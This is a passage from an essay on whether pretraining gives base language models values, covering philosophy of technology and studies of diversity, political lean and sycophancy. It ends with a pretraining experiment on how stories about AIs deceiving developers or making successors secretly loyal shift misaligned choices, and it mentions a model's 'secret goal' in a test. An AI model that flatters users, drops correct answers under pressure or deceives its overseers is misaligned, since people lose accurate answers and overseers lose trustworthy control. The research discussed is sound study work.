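A developer can replace a filter or tokeniser that produces a lean they dislike. Substantivists make the bolder claim that learning to predict text carries values of its own, which end up in the model whatever text developers train it on. If they are right, two laboratories with opposite politics and no training text in common would still produce models that lean the same way in some respect, and better data would not remove that lean.

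### The power station on the Rhine

Jacques Ellul argued that technique, meaning efficient methods of every kind, had become autonomous. In Feenberg's summary, technique defines all modern societies, whatever their political ideology, and keeps expanding until no older way of life remains outside it. Something like this may happen among AI laboratories, because competition favours those that use the most efficient method, whatever values their leaders hold. A laboratory that refused on principle to train on scraped web text would probably end up with a worse model and lose customers to less scrupulous rivals.

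That would explain why laboratories use similar methods, but not why the method should favour anything besides efficiency. Feenberg illustrates this further claim with fast food. An instrumentalist can say that a well-made burger nourishes people as well as a family dinner does, with less trouble. The substantivist replies that this comparison treats eating as a way of taking in calories and leaves out the ritual of the shared meal. Similarly, someone who has a model draft a letter of condolence gets the letter without spending half an hour thinking about the dead person. This is a real loss, but it comes from using a model to write, and it would occur even if the model's prose favoured no view.

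In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Heidegger accepts that the instrumental definition is correct, since a power station, for example, is a means to an end that people have set. But he thinks a correct definition can miss what is essential, which for him is how the world appears to people who live with modern technology. An old windmill turns when the wind blows and stores no energy. A hydroelectric plant makes the Rhine a supplier of water power, and even the scenic river becomes something on call for tour groups. Heidegger calls things that stand ready in this way "standing-reserve". People are drawn in too, such as the forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now serves the demand for paper. The newspapers printed on that paper make public opinion "available on demand".

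Pretraining fits this description well. Heidegger says modern technology unlocks, transforms, stores and distributes energy. Developers scrape text, cut it into tokens, store its regularities in a file of weights and distribute the file. A prayer, a divorce petition and a joke all become sequences of tokens, and the loss formula treats their tokens the same way. Heidegger contrasts the dammed river with Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine", but pretraining turns the hymn into training data too.

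Still, Heidegger's critique gives no reason to expect a base model to favour one answer over another. He holds that the essence of technology is nothing technological. His complaint is about how a civilisation sees the world, and it would apply just as well to a tree plantation, or to a model that reproduced every human opinion in perfect proportion. Feenberg objects that the critique is too abstract to distinguish efficient weapons from efficient medicines. For the same reason, it would not distinguish a model trained on medical textbooks from one trained on recruiting propaganda.

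Feenberg contrasts money, which seems to serve any way of life, with religion, which commits people to one. Substantive theorists think technology is like religion, and even more persuasive because nobody has to believe in it. If they are right about base models, text prediction must exclude some ideas of how to live. The obvious candidates are the ideas that few people write about. To make the theory specific enough to test, a substantivist could argue that training rewards a model for fitting what is frequent, so it favours majorities over minorities and convention over originality, whatever the majority thinks.

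### What happens to a five per cent opinion

Suppose that 5% of the passages about a proposed dam oppose it and the rest support it, and that nothing earlier in a passage reveals which side its writer takes. If a model gives opposition a probability of q, its average loss on that choice is

−0.05 log q − 0.95 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.05/q = 0.95/(1 − q). This gives q = 0.05, so an ideal predictor keeps the minority view at exactly 5%.

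| Probability given to opposition | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 20% | 0.292 |
| 5% | 0.199 |
| 1% | 0.240 |
| 0.1% | 0.346 |
| 0% | infinite |

Ignoring the minority increases a model's loss because the logarithm heavily penalizes giving a low probability to text that then appears. A model that gives opposition a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9 every time an opponent turns up. The substantivist's argument would work for an objective that gave a point for each correct guess. A model could then score 95% by always guessing support, but only 90.5% by randomly guessing opposition 5% of the time. That objective would train a model to ignore the minority, but developers do not use it for pretraining.

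An ideal predictor also uses context. If a passage begins with a salmon fisherman describing his river, the predictor should assign opposition a probability far above 5%, and it should be able to continue in the fisherman's voice for pages.

Real models have limited capacity, unlike ideal predictors, and rare patterns contribute little to the total loss. Suppose a model could reduce its loss by 0.01 per token on 100 million tokens of newspaper English, or by 1 per token on 500,000 tokens of a small community's idiom. The total reduction would be 1,000,000 for newspaper English and 500,000 for the idiom, so a model without room for both will reduce its loss more by learning newspaper English, even though the improvement per token is a hundred times smaller. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that such models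 tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

The model's poor imitation of rare views is the best case for a value in the technique, since any large collection of text will contain some rare views. But the text determines which views those are. If 95% of the passages had opposed the dam, the model would have imitated the dam's supporters badly. Imitating people badly also isn't the same as siding with the majority, because the model might caricature the fisherman without turning him into a supporter.

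The way people sample from a model can reduce a minority view's share much more. Many users lower the "temperature", a setting T that raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a single token settles which side a passage takes, a temperature of 0.6 reduces opposition to the dam from 5% to 0.7%. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen total. With top-p at 0.95, support alone reaches the total and opposition disappears. An instrumentalist can fairly attribute this to the users, since they can also leave the probabilities unchanged.

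Finally, the share of text that expresses a view may differ from the share of people who hold it. If 20% of residents oppose the dam but each writes a quarter as much as a supporter, they produce about 6% of the text, and an ideal predictor will reproduce that 6%. Filtering the text can change the share again, but neither effect comes from the prediction objective.

### Do base models flatten people?

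The arithmetic suggests that pretraining should preserve most human variety. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* by comparing models with people's behavior in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each participant's transcript covers the entire session, including the instructions. In one experiment, people were asked to press E if a word existed in English and R if it didn't. The participant in the paper's example pressed R for "seaplane", and a model that predicts people well has to allow for such mistakes.

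The researchers gave models these transcripts and measured their average loss on the human responses alone. They compared post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their base models, using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The post-trained models were worse at predicting these responses in almost every comparison, but the effects were small. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images, all below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

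Newer base models in the Qwen family predicted people better than older ones, while the gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew:

| Generation | Average gap (d) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Newer base models have become better at predicting real people, including their errors and inconsistencies. We would expect the opposite if getting better at predicting text pushed models towards a bland average. Post-trained models predict people less well than base models do, and overconfidence alone doesn't explain the gap. Their top guess matched the human choice less often than before post-training, which wouldn't happen if they had only become more certain of the same answers.

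Base models' strong performance here is unsurprising, because the researchers scored them with the same kind of loss that pretraining minimises. Most of the experiments concern topics such as gambling, memory and word recognition. A few concern moral judgement, but the overall result is about human-likeness, not about values. Even the best model, Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 1.557, equivalent to giving each actual response a probability of about 21%, though part of that loss may be due to noise that no model could predict.

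Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and education also made almost no difference to the models' predictions, changing them by a d of at most 0.02 in either direction. This may be because the rest of the transcript reveals more about a person than those labels do. It also fits the earlier point that a few demographic facts do not specify a person.

A model can be good at predicting what people write without writing as variedly as a group of people would. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with twelve versions or settings of its post-trained descendants on 15 tasks. They generated 16 outputs for each prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The reasoning model kept 38% of the base model's diversity and the conversational model 34%, while models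 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Sixteen outputs from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the finished assistants. The assistants often used a wider vocabulary to express the same content.

The loss was especially large on prompts about contested topics, where the reasoning model's responses were 78% less diverse than the base model's on one dataset. The researchers may have understated the base model's variety, because they used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every model, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0. But some of that variety consisted of mistakes. On school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the reasoning model in 93%. A judging model also rated the assistants' stories above the base model's more than 97% of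 the time, even though the assistants' stories were more alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also found a large drop in diversity after instruction tuning when models wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time".

Some evidence supports the other side. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that base models already contain much of the sameness that people notice in assistants. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they planned to test. When they asked the tuned model for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt and language, it tended to use the same image for each topic, but its metaphors about hope were more varied.

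They then tried to change these favourites by adding one food metaphor per topic to the training examples. One example gave "time is a sandwich" as the answer to the exact prompt used later in testing, but the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Repeating the sandwich metaphor five to seven times did change the model's preference. By contrast, a single example of an image the model already favoured raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Prompting alone also made base models converge in much the same way.

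This is better evidence for the substantivist than anything in the formula, particularly since a preliminary analysis found that how often an image appears in the training text does not by itself predict which images the model favours. Something in how models learn may be adding to the effect. But an ideal predictor would not match that overall frequency either. It would match how often people choose the image when asked for a metaphor about time. If half of them would say "river", a model that gives that answer half the time has not reduced the variety of their answers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people the same question.

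The two studies of diversity are compatible, because a base model can be varied across most of what it writes and still be repetitive when a prompt calls for the kind of answer an assistant gives. The repetition of certain metaphors in an assistant's answers does not show that pretraining reduced everyone's writing to them.

### Can a model learn facts without values?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives a different reason to think that prediction carries values. No system can consider every possible answer to a question. Even with a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers 500 words long. An intelligent system must therefore ignore almost everything, and the paper argues that values help people do this by making some things seem relevant and others not. Language models get the same benefit from learning which continuations are plausible, so the paper argues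 that they learn values along with knowledge.

Much of this is convincing. Newspaper reports of a flood give the number of people killed, then perhaps the number of houses destroyed, and almost never the number of worms killed. A model that predicts such reports has to learn this order of importance, which is a value judgment rather than a fact about floods. Filtering opinion pieces out of the training data would not remove it, because ordinary news reports contain it too.

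The paper uses two examples to illustrate its claim that models give ethical answers by default. It says that a model given "Killing innocent people is" will continue with something like "morally wrong", and that a model asked to design a system for maximising paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh. Neither example is an experiment on a base model. The paper discusses chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as a crucial part of their training. The paperclip example also assumes a system that answers requests, whereas a base model might continue the text with a second question, as if on an exam, or with a story in which the system does harm the factory's workers.

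The paper acknowledges that discussions of the original paperclip thought experiment might be an exception. Claude Opus 4's "secret goal" of making paperclips, from the earlier test, suggests that this exception is important. A morally absurd continuation can still be plausible in a particular kind of document.

More generally, the argument depends on authors usually expressing views their readers find morally acceptable. Many do, but people also write extremist manifestos, racist jokes and threats to former partners, and novelists write convincing murderers. If the sentence about killing innocent people comes from a warlord's speech in a thriller, "sometimes necessary" may be a better prediction than "wrong". Learning facts and values together therefore gives a model cruel values along with kind ones, and the context determines which it uses. The paper itself says that models give answers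 with different and even inconsistent values depending on the prompt.

A model trained on human writing will almost inevitably learn what people care about. This is a problem for an instrumentalist who thinks pretraining supplies only facts, but it doesn't establish the strong substantive claim that learning to predict text carries values of its own, because the values come from the writing. A model trained only on chess moves would not learn them. A substantivist could make the weaker claim that some values, such as caring more about people than worms, are so widespread in human writing that no realistic choice of text would remove them. That may well be true, but it would be odd to attribute those values to the training technique.

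### More like a price than a creed

Farrell and colleagues compare large models with older ways of using information gathered by others, such as print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises an enormous number of decisions, so a buyer can act on it without knowing how the goods were made. They call such summaries "lossy" because they leave out details that nobody can recover from them. Those details can be very important. Before 2008, for example, central banks managed the economy with a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the financial crisis were building up.

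The comparison explains how a technology can have large effects on culture without embodying an idea of the good life. Farrell and colleagues also leave open whether large models will make culture more uniform or more varied. Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would make life more uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Large models might add to the uniformity because they handle rare cases badly, but people might also build groups of models that represent different perspectives and have them debate. Earlier technologies changed as people developed institutions around them, such as editors and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banks. This account is closer to Feenberg's view than to Ellul's because it gives people some control over the outcome.

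It also makes base models look more like money than like religion, although Feenberg thinks money stops being neutral when people use it outside its proper place. People who try to buy love get something other than love, and those who organise their whole lives around money have made a substantive choice. A polling company that replaced its respondents with a base model would be making a choice of that kind, because it would no longer be asking people for their views, even if it still reported about the right share of opposition to the dam.

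## What leanings do base models show before fine-tuning?

An instrumentalist expects a base model to have no leanings until someone trains it further or prompts it for a purpose. This is hard to test, because a base model given a survey question may just write more survey questions. Researchers have to infer its leanings from probabilities or from text it produces in other settings. Some of the most striking results reflect the format of the test.

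### Questioning a model that does not answer

The most direct method is to write out a question with lettered options, end the prompt with "Answer:", and read the probability the model gives each letter. This gives a graded result without generating any text. It works less well for a political question asked on its own. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* that "yes" and "no" were usually not even among a base model's ten most probable next tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02% and "no" 0.01%, the model favours "yes" by two to one, but it would almost never produce either word.

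The researchers gave the model a nearly completed questionnaire. Each prompt contained one Swiss member of parliament's answers to 60 political questions, followed by a further statement for the model to answer as that member would. They repeated this for 192 members and seven further statements. The bias score is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who said yes, so bias is measured against the answers of a particular group of people rather than an even split.

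The method gives fairly stable results. When the researchers reworded a statement in 50 ways, the scores of two Llama 3.1 base models had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the instruction-tuned versions. But stability alone proves little, because replacing the politicians' answers with random ones changed the scores but left them nearly as stable.

Another approach is to let the model write freely and have a person or a second model classify the result. This is closer to how people use models, but base models produce a lot of malformed text, which researchers have to discard. The discarded outputs may also differ from the rest in other ways. Summaries are a useful special case of free writing because the researcher can compare the output with the original and see whether the values expressed have changed.

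### When the format looks like an opinion

The base version of OLMo, an earlier model in the Allen Institute's series, answered "no" in all 1,222 of its predictions in the Swiss test. The predictions covered only seven statements, which the model answered on behalf of many politicians. A "no" sounds liberal when the statement is that punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them, but it would sound conservative if the statement favoured redistribution, so the model was probably expressing neither view. Haller and colleagues found that the pattern disappeared when they shortened the list of earlier answers, and that the last answer before the target statement strongly influenced the prediction.

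The Llama base models gave more varied answers, but their largest biases also have a simple explanation. About 89% of the Swiss politicians agreed that digitalisation offers far more opportunities than risks, and about 30% agreed that a child does best with one parent at home full-time. A model that always gave "yes" a probability of 50% would have a bias of −39 points on the first statement and +20 on the second. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored −23.5 and +21. On the other five statements, where the politicians were more evenly divided, its bias was at most 8.2 points in either direction. Most of this bias seems to reflect a lack of information about the respondents rather than pessimism about digitalisation or a preference for traditional family roles. On a scale from liberal to conservative, neither the base nor the instruction-tuned Llama models leaned consistently either way.

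A score near the middle can also mislead. The Political Compass is an online test that turns agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions into a position on an economic and a social axis. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the test's scoring formula and applied it to answering strategies that ignore the propositions. Always picking the first option, "strongly disagree", gives an economic score of 0 and a social score of +4.36 on a scale from −10 to +10, which looks clearly authoritarian. If the researcher also reverses the order of the options and of their letters, and averages the results, the same strategy gives a score of zero on both axes, as does random guessing.

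Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the study's eight models, landed near the centre of the political map. Half of its individual answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as would be expected from a model that ignored the propositions. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the figure was about 70%. All eight models were instruction-tuned, and the study's "base" condition only means that the prompt assigned no persona, so its coordinates don't measure the leanings of base models. The same caution about central scores applies to base models, which follow test instructions even less reliably. A base model that lands near the centre may have moderate views or may not be responding to the questions.

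### An Australian gun law in American English

The best-known example of a base model changing the values in a text comes from 2021, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was available to only a few researchers and had little additional training. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical writing from several countries. They chose texts whose values differed from the ones that surveys find common in the United States.

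One passage came from Australia's firearms policy, which describes owning a gun as a privilege that depends on public safety. A summary of it warned that the government would eventually confiscate all firearms and end the right to self-defence, and told Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. This is a very good example, but it was one of six outputs. Four of the others kept the original values reasonably well, and one blamed the Greens. With so few attempts, the true rate of summaries like the one about confiscation could be below 1% or above 60%.

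Other texts fared worse:

| Source text | Outputs | Kept the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms policy | 6 | 4 |
| Simone de Beauvoir, *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | 20 | 6 |
| French government on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 |

In her passage, de Beauvoir mocks men who want a woman to resist them before she gives in. GPT-3 turned it into dating advice saying that women find nice men boring and dangerous men exciting. Merkel had said that Germany's treatment of refugees should follow from its constitution, but one of GPT-3's summaries described the speaker as calling for limits on immigration.

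This shows that the model could replace the values in a text even when the user's instruction gave it no obvious reason to. An instrumentalist who says that the user supplies the purpose has to explain why users who wanted a summary of Merkel would so often get something she had not said. The instrumentalist could reply that the model was not strictly following an instruction. Half of the gun prompts used "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), which people put before summaries but also before sarcastic comments on what they have just quoted. A model that continues a quoted gun law with an angry forum post may have predicted that kind of page quite well, but the post is still a poor summary, and the user would have had no warning.

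The evidence that the replacement values are American is weaker. The researchers selected texts that differed from American opinion, so any change was likely to look like a move towards it. They ran few American texts for comparison, and one of these, a speech by Malcolm X, also produced outputs so hostile that the researchers did not publish them. The Merkel summary calling for limits was in German, and many Germans were calling for limits at the time. The coding was also a matter of judgement. The seven summaries of the UN convention coded as faithful apparently include one that calls abortion a human right, which the quoted article does not say.

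Johnson and colleagues describe their examples as illustrative, not statistically representative. They also saw the model change during testing because OpenAI was making undocumented updates, and nobody can now repeat the experiment. Their results are good evidence that an early, lightly trained model could do this, but they don't establish how often it did, or that a current base model would.

### Base models rarely choose "neutral"

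Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries. They prompted models to identify the position in each post and then respond with support, opposition, neutrality or uncertainty. They worded the question in five ways, using terms such as agreement, support and alignment. For three models, they compared the base version with the instruction-tuned one.

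| Model | Neutral answers, base | Neutral answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Osman and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the later versions to be more politically neutral. If so, these models decline to take sides mostly because of post-training, which is an odd result for the theory that models begin neutral and acquire values in post-training.

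A base model can answer "support" or "oppose" without having a political side. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "support" a 40% probability, "oppose" 35% and "neutral" 25%. At temperature zero it will answer "support" every time, and a table of its answers will show no neutrality. People who reply to politicians online also seldom write that they are neutral, so a model that predicts such replies well will rarely answer "neutral".

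The base models were not very consistent in the sides they took. Even when the researchers left out the neutral and unsure answers, agreement across the five ways of asking was 70.1% for the Llama base model, 67.8% for Gemma and 63.0% for Qwen. The comparison shows a difference in how readily models take sides, which matters to anyone building an automatic commentator on a base model, but the researchers don't report whether the base models favoured left-wing or right-wing politicians.

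### Deference to whoever spoke last

Another possible leaning is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Many researchers have attributed it to post-training, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether base models show it too. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the conflict by distinguishing two behaviours.

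The first leaning is to defer to a claim that appears in the prompt before the question. Researchers gave four base models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the sentence changed the odds between the options. This is more informative than counting changed answers, because two models can be equally suggestible but differ in how certain they were to begin with. If a model gives the right option a probability of 60% and a wrong one 30%, the odds are two to one, and a claim that triples the odds of the wrong option will change the answer. If another model starts at 90% and 3%, the same claim reduces the odds from thirty to one to ten to one, and the answer stays the same.

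Every base model deferred in this sense, and a claim by a professor moved it more than a claim by a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". This could be consistent with neutral prediction, since answers in real documents probably tend to agree with the experts quoted just before them. But a good share of the effect had nothing to do with expertise. Mentioning an option, in a sentence like "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of the professor's endorsement. The unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as a bare mention. A reader who believed the description of the stranger would become less inclined to choose B when the stranger recommended it, but none of the models did.

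The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. The Llama 3.1 8B base model abandoned no more than about 20% of its correct answers, whether its confidence in them had been low or high. Its instruction-tuned version abandoned nearly all of the correct answers in which it had the least confidence. Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims during pretraining and to give in to objections during post-training.

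Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the same Llama base model along with two others and found much more sycophancy:

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 65.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.4% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 41.2% | 52.9% | 47.5% |

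Llama's 59% probably differs from the figure of 20% or less because the objections were different. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated from simple disagreement to reasons and citations, and a second model judged the written answers. Yao and colleagues also tried an objection that named a different answer, and the Llama base model then switched about half the time. So this model seems more likely to switch when an objection names a specific alternative than when it only expresses doubt, especially if the alternative comes with a citation.

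In the opinion test, the model reads about the user's background and beliefs, then chooses which of two positions is right. A score of 50% would mean that the model sided with the user half the time. All three base models scored about 72%, but this may not reflect agreement, because a base model that has just read a person's description of their politics may be predicting what that person would say next.

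The results also depend on the training stage tested. SmolLM3's rate of dropping correct answers was 65.9% before midtraining and 24.5% afterwards, so critics and defenders of base models could each cite the version that supports their view. Both versions come before supervised fine-tuning, although some midtraining data was already in the form of chats with an assistant.

Most of the evidence on morality concerns what models represent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each of seven base models has a separate internal direction for each of the five concerns in moral foundations theory, a psychological account that separates care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. However, the separation only had to be somewhat better than chance to count. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that much the same internal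 components process moral sentences before and after instruction tuning. These findings support only the weak claim that base models represent values.

### Do the documents explain the lean?

People have said for several years that chatbots lean left. The usual explanation is that the people who rated responses passed on their own liberal values, and Debevc and colleagues cite Santurkar and colleagues (2023) for this. Feng and colleagues (2023) traced political bias from pretraining text into tools for detecting hate speech and misinformation. Neither 2023 study measured how much political material a whole training corpus contains.

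Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured the political leaning of the pretraining data for three models whose training data is public and does not overlap. They drew between about 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each pretraining corpus and had two language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. Roughly 94% to 95% were neither, a category that includes both non-political text, such as recipes, and centrist editorials. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were about twice as common as right-leaning ones. When the researchers tested the labelling method on news articles, it missed more left-leaning ones than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. For most of the corpora, they also counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, without using a classifier,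 and found an imbalance in the same direction.

They then compared the documents with the models on eight issues, such as the welfare state, migration, and law and order. For the documents, the stance on an issue is

(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The documents' score is +1 if every document that takes a side supports the policy and −1 if every one opposes it. To test the models, the study used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one about free childcare. It put each statement in six versions, including a negation and a reversal, so that a model that always said "agree" would not seem to have a consistent opinion. It ran each version with twelve prompts and sampled each prompt 30 times, which gave up to 2,160 answers per statement.

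| Base model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation between documents and model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Falcon2 11B | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 12B | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

The first figure for OLMo 3 is for its main pretraining data. Its midtraining data had a ratio of 1.66 and a correlation of 0.91. The base model supported more welfare spending, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed tighter migration rules. Its later versions leaned the same way but answered more consistently. On two of the eight issues, the base model had no statistically significant stance.

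This is the best available evidence of a political lean in base models. The lean is hard to attribute to raters, because nobody had rated these models' responses. OLMo 3's midtraining included instruction data that may carry an assistant's opinions, so it is important that Falcon shows nearly as strong a correlation. Pythia fits less well. Its corpus had the largest excess of left-leaning documents, yet it was the only model whose answers slightly favoured restricting migration. Many of its answers were also invalid, so this may be another case of weak signal.

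### What the correlation leaves open

Ceron and colleagues say plainly that they found an association and not a cause. The correlations rest on eight points each, and the 95% interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A more serious problem is that the corpora resemble one another. Their stances on the eight issues have an average correlation of 0.96, even though they don't share documents. Suppose two corpora correlate at exactly 0.96, and OLMo 3 correlates with its own corpus at 0.92. Its correlation with the other corpus, which it never trained on, must then be at least

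0.92 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.77

So a high correlation can't show that a model got its stances from its own documents in particular, because any other process that gives every model trained on English web text roughly the same profile could also produce one. The text is still the sensible default explanation, since it is hard to see where else a model that has only read text would learn that welfare and environmental protection go together. But to find out whether different documents would have produced a different model, researchers have to change the documents and train again.

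A correlation also doesn't show that a model's stances match its corpus's in strength. If a corpus has stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model has stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect, but the model is three times as one-sided. An instrumentalist who says that the model merely reflects what people wrote needs the stances to match in strength, which is difficult to check when the corpus's are measured by counting documents and the model's by its answers to a questionnaire.

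Even if a model's leanings were exactly as strong as those in its training text, the model would be only as neutral as the choice of text. The four sets of pretraining and midtraining text that Ceron and colleagues examined all leaned in the same direction, but on economic policy some had a stance about twice as strong as others. Models that matched these sets exactly would therefore differ in how strongly their output opposed free-market policies. Ceron and colleagues think real political neutrality is impossible, partly because giving every view an equal chance would include defenses of Nazism. They ask developers to document the composition of the data, and don't recommend using equal numbers of documents for each side.

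The Swiss questionnaire avoids some of this by comparing the model with people instead of documents, but someone still has to choose which people. In a 2019 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 47% of Americans said protecting the right to own guns was more important than controlling gun ownership. In a 2016 survey, 85% of Australians said their country's strict gun laws were about right or not strong enough. A base model that defended gun rights in 47% of its continuations would match the American figure, but an Australian could fairly call it biased.

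## Can pretraining data alone change how a model behaves?

The most direct way to test whether text causes a lean in a model is to change the text, train again from scratch and compare. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters that shared a design and training method but differed in what their training text contained about AI systems. They estimate that training each model costs about $35,000, so few people run such experiments.

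The researchers wanted to test the assumption that pretraining yields a fairly neutral model, which gets its values later. Their alternative is that a model learns how AIs behave from what people write about them. Web text includes stories about HAL 9000 and Skynet, and many technical essays about how an AI might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text and prompted to continue as an AI may predict that the AI will deceive someone. If it does, warnings about misaligned AI (AI that deceives people, grabs power or resists correction) would help to produce it, a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment.

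On this hypothesis, the text changes the model's *alignment prior*, the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a given persona. In the earlier example about cheating in an exam, the model's answer was a weighted average over the personas who might be speaking. The alignment prior for an AI is the same kind of average when the prompt begins "You are an artificial intelligence". A base model has different priors for a nurse or a pirate, which the experiment didn't try to change.

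### One method, four collections of text

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the base models would be familiar with the test format. The first model trained on the web text as it was.

For the second, the researchers filtered out most writing about AI. A program removed any document that contained a listed term, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", or that mentioned a robot or other intelligent entity together with a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating some of the remaining documents. They preferred removing too much to missing something, and the filter also removed a document that is mostly an advertisement for a professional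 networking course.

The third and fourth models were trained on the ordinary web text plus extra documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. Each describes an AI in a high-stakes situation, what it did, and why it rejected the alternative. The AIs behave badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

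To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action usually gives the AI an advantage. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from the textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them, so they could use these to check whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't describe.

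| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

These are base models, so the differences can't come from raters or any other part of post-training. The drop from 45% to 9% is very large for a change to 1% of the tokens. The aligned stories had about the same effect on the held-out questions, so the drop isn't just due to memorised answers. The misaligned stories had a much smaller effect, and none on the held-out questions.

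### How much of this is guessing?

A model that guesses between the two options will choose the misaligned action half the time. So will a model that always picks the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The 45% score for ordinary web text is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a model guesses on 80% of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on a quarter of the rest. It will score 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25%, or 45%. If it guesses on only 24% of the questions and is otherwise the same, it will score 31%.

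So the gap between the first two models might partly reflect how often each responded to the content of the questions. One reason to suspect this is that the model trained on ordinary web text was the most inclined to pick an option because of its position. Guessing can't explain the result for the aligned stories, because a model that guessed on more than 18% of the questions would have scored above 9%. But the possibility of guessing makes the evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment weaker than the evidence for the effect of aligned stories.

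Another part of the study gives better evidence that misaligned stories matter. The researchers added the stories only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training afterward. The late versions used less than a tenth as much of this text.

| When the stories came | Misaligned stories, base | Misaligned stories, post-trained | Aligned stories, base | Aligned stories, post-trained |
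|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| At the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% | 0.9% | 9.4% |

A model can't reach 73.5% by guessing. On the held-out questions, the same model chose the misaligned action 67.9% of the time. These results show that pretraining text can strongly shift the behavior of the same kind of base model in either direction.

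### After identical post-training

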